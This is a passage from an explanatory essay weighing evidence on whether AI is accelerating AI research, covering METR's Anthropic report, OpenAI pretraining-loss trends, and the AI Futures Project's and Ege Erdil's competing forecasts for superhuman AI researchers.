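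Improving AI in every field may still require knowledge of each one. Patel paid for a study of training data from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data accounted for more of the progress in *pretraining*, the first stage of training, than better model designs. Most of the improvement came from filtering data and generating artificial data, which AI researchers can do without knowing about law or medicine. But *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes a $10 billion industry that hires specialists in fields such as private equity to design practice tasks for the later stages of training. If companies still need those specialists, automating AI researchers would cover only part of the work of improving AI.

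### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The main evidence for a speed-up is a November report by METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and guessed that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. It would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Patel also cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude led more than 26% of its research and development work by August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the heaviest tenth of AI users among its researchers went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to over $7,000 during the summer. (That is a measure of how much they used AI, not of how much it helped.)

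Outsiders cannot fully check METR's estimate. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) points out that Anthropic commissioned the report and removed the most useful evidence from the published version, saying it might help competitors. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, so it had a reason to want its progress to look fast. The estimate could still be right, but readers have to take more of it on trust than they would with a computer-checked proof.

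*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed 13 models that OpenAI had tested on the same unseen material from its own code. The models' loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

AI may not have caused the fall in loss. The LessWrong user gw proposes in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and benefited from two years of ordinary human research all at once. If so, much of the fall was catching up and will not continue at the same rate. gw does not claim to know whether this is right. Loss is easy to measure, but it is still hard to know why it fell, and Patel's first premise depends on the reason.

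The research tasks that AI completes inside AI companies are much shorter than benchmark trends suggest, according to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026). For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the lengths implied by the trends are 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings (2⁵ = 32). If task lengths were growing as fast in real work as on benchmarks, real work would stay behind by the time five doublings take. Naam argues that they are growing more slowly in real work, in which case the delay keeps getting longer.

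### The AI Futures Project's change of mind

The AI Futures Project drew even stronger conclusions than Patel, but mathematics was not its main evidence. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, had earlier put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029 at only 50%.

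The group calls METR's report the biggest single influence on its forecasts. It also extended several trends:

| What the group used | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Recent progress in "research taste" (skill at judging which research to do) | July or September 2027 |
| How much AI speeds up staff, by their own account | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
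| Growth in AI's help with software research as models improve | July or December 2027 |
| Its earlier model, limited to cases that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The methods behind the five dates overlap, so counting them as independent would repeat the radiologists' mistake of treating a second reading of the same X-ray as new evidence. METR's estimate and the automation levels both come from Anthropic, and the group's own model matches METR's figure because the group discarded the cases that didn't match it. Staff may also overestimate how much AI helps them, as the programmers in METR's 2025 trial did.

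METR calculates that its estimate implies a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In August, even its most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. How much the estimate should change someone's mind depends on how often METR would report such a figure by mistake. Suppose someone thinks the chance of this speed-up is 4%, and METR would report it 80% of the time if it were real. If METR would also report it 10% of the time when it was not real, that person should raise their probability to 25%. If METR would make that mistake only 2% of the time, they should raise it to about 63%.

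The group has changed its dates before. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reported that by April, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter forecasts. It is sensible to revise a forecast in response to new evidence, but large changes within three months suggest that the dates are less certain than they look.

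### The longer forecasts

Other forecasters expect a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an "intelligence explosion" before 2029 will make AI better than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. They agree that even a 20% chance would be a reason for society to prepare.

| Forecaster | What AI would be able to do | Forecast |
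|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Replace the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Beat top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Patel | Match the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Automate all work | Median 2040 |

Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do at the Olympiad, but this does not mean that Erdil is underestimating AI now. Unlike the work in many jobs, Olympiad problems have answers that can be checked. It would also be an overgeneralization to conclude from one bad forecast that every cautious forecast about AI is too low.

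One of Erdil's reasons for expecting delays has little to do with how clever AI is. *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a 2025 podcast episode with Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu, compares AI to the Industrial Revolution. More horsepower was only part of that change, which also needed new kinds of farming, transport, law and finance, and people moving to cities. Very smart AI systems might likewise be only one of many things needed to automate the economy. Patel could reply that AI better than every expert would soon supply the rest. Erdil's median forecast of 2040 is much earlier than the episode's title suggests, though the two may not refer to exactly the same milestone.

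### What would settle it

The forecasts that can be checked so far cover particular benchmarks, the Olympiad, and the first year of *AI 2027*. Some overestimated progress and others underestimated it, and none tested whether AI could replace researchers or run a company. Much of the disagreement should be easier to judge by the end of 2027.

If AI companies still depend on human researchers in 2028, the AI Futures Project's main forecast will have been wrong, unless the companies deliberately slowed down. Patel could still be right about 2030. A good test before then would be to ask models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. If models matched the human result several times, on different problems, that would be strong evidence for Patel's view that AI research is like mathematics. If they kept failing even as they improved, that would suggest AI research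 needs something mathematics did not.

OpenAI's loss figures should also help. If gw is right that the company was catching up, the loss should soon fall more slowly. If it kept falling at 0.156 a year through 2027, that explanation would be much less likely, though researchers would still have to separate AI's contribution from that of more computing power. For METR's estimate, the most useful evidence would be a similar study of another company, with the data open to outsiders.

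Some impressive achievements would not show which of the two sides is right. Erdil, whose median forecast is 2040, expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam, a large online store, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If that happens, it will make striking headlines, but it will also match what Erdil predicted.
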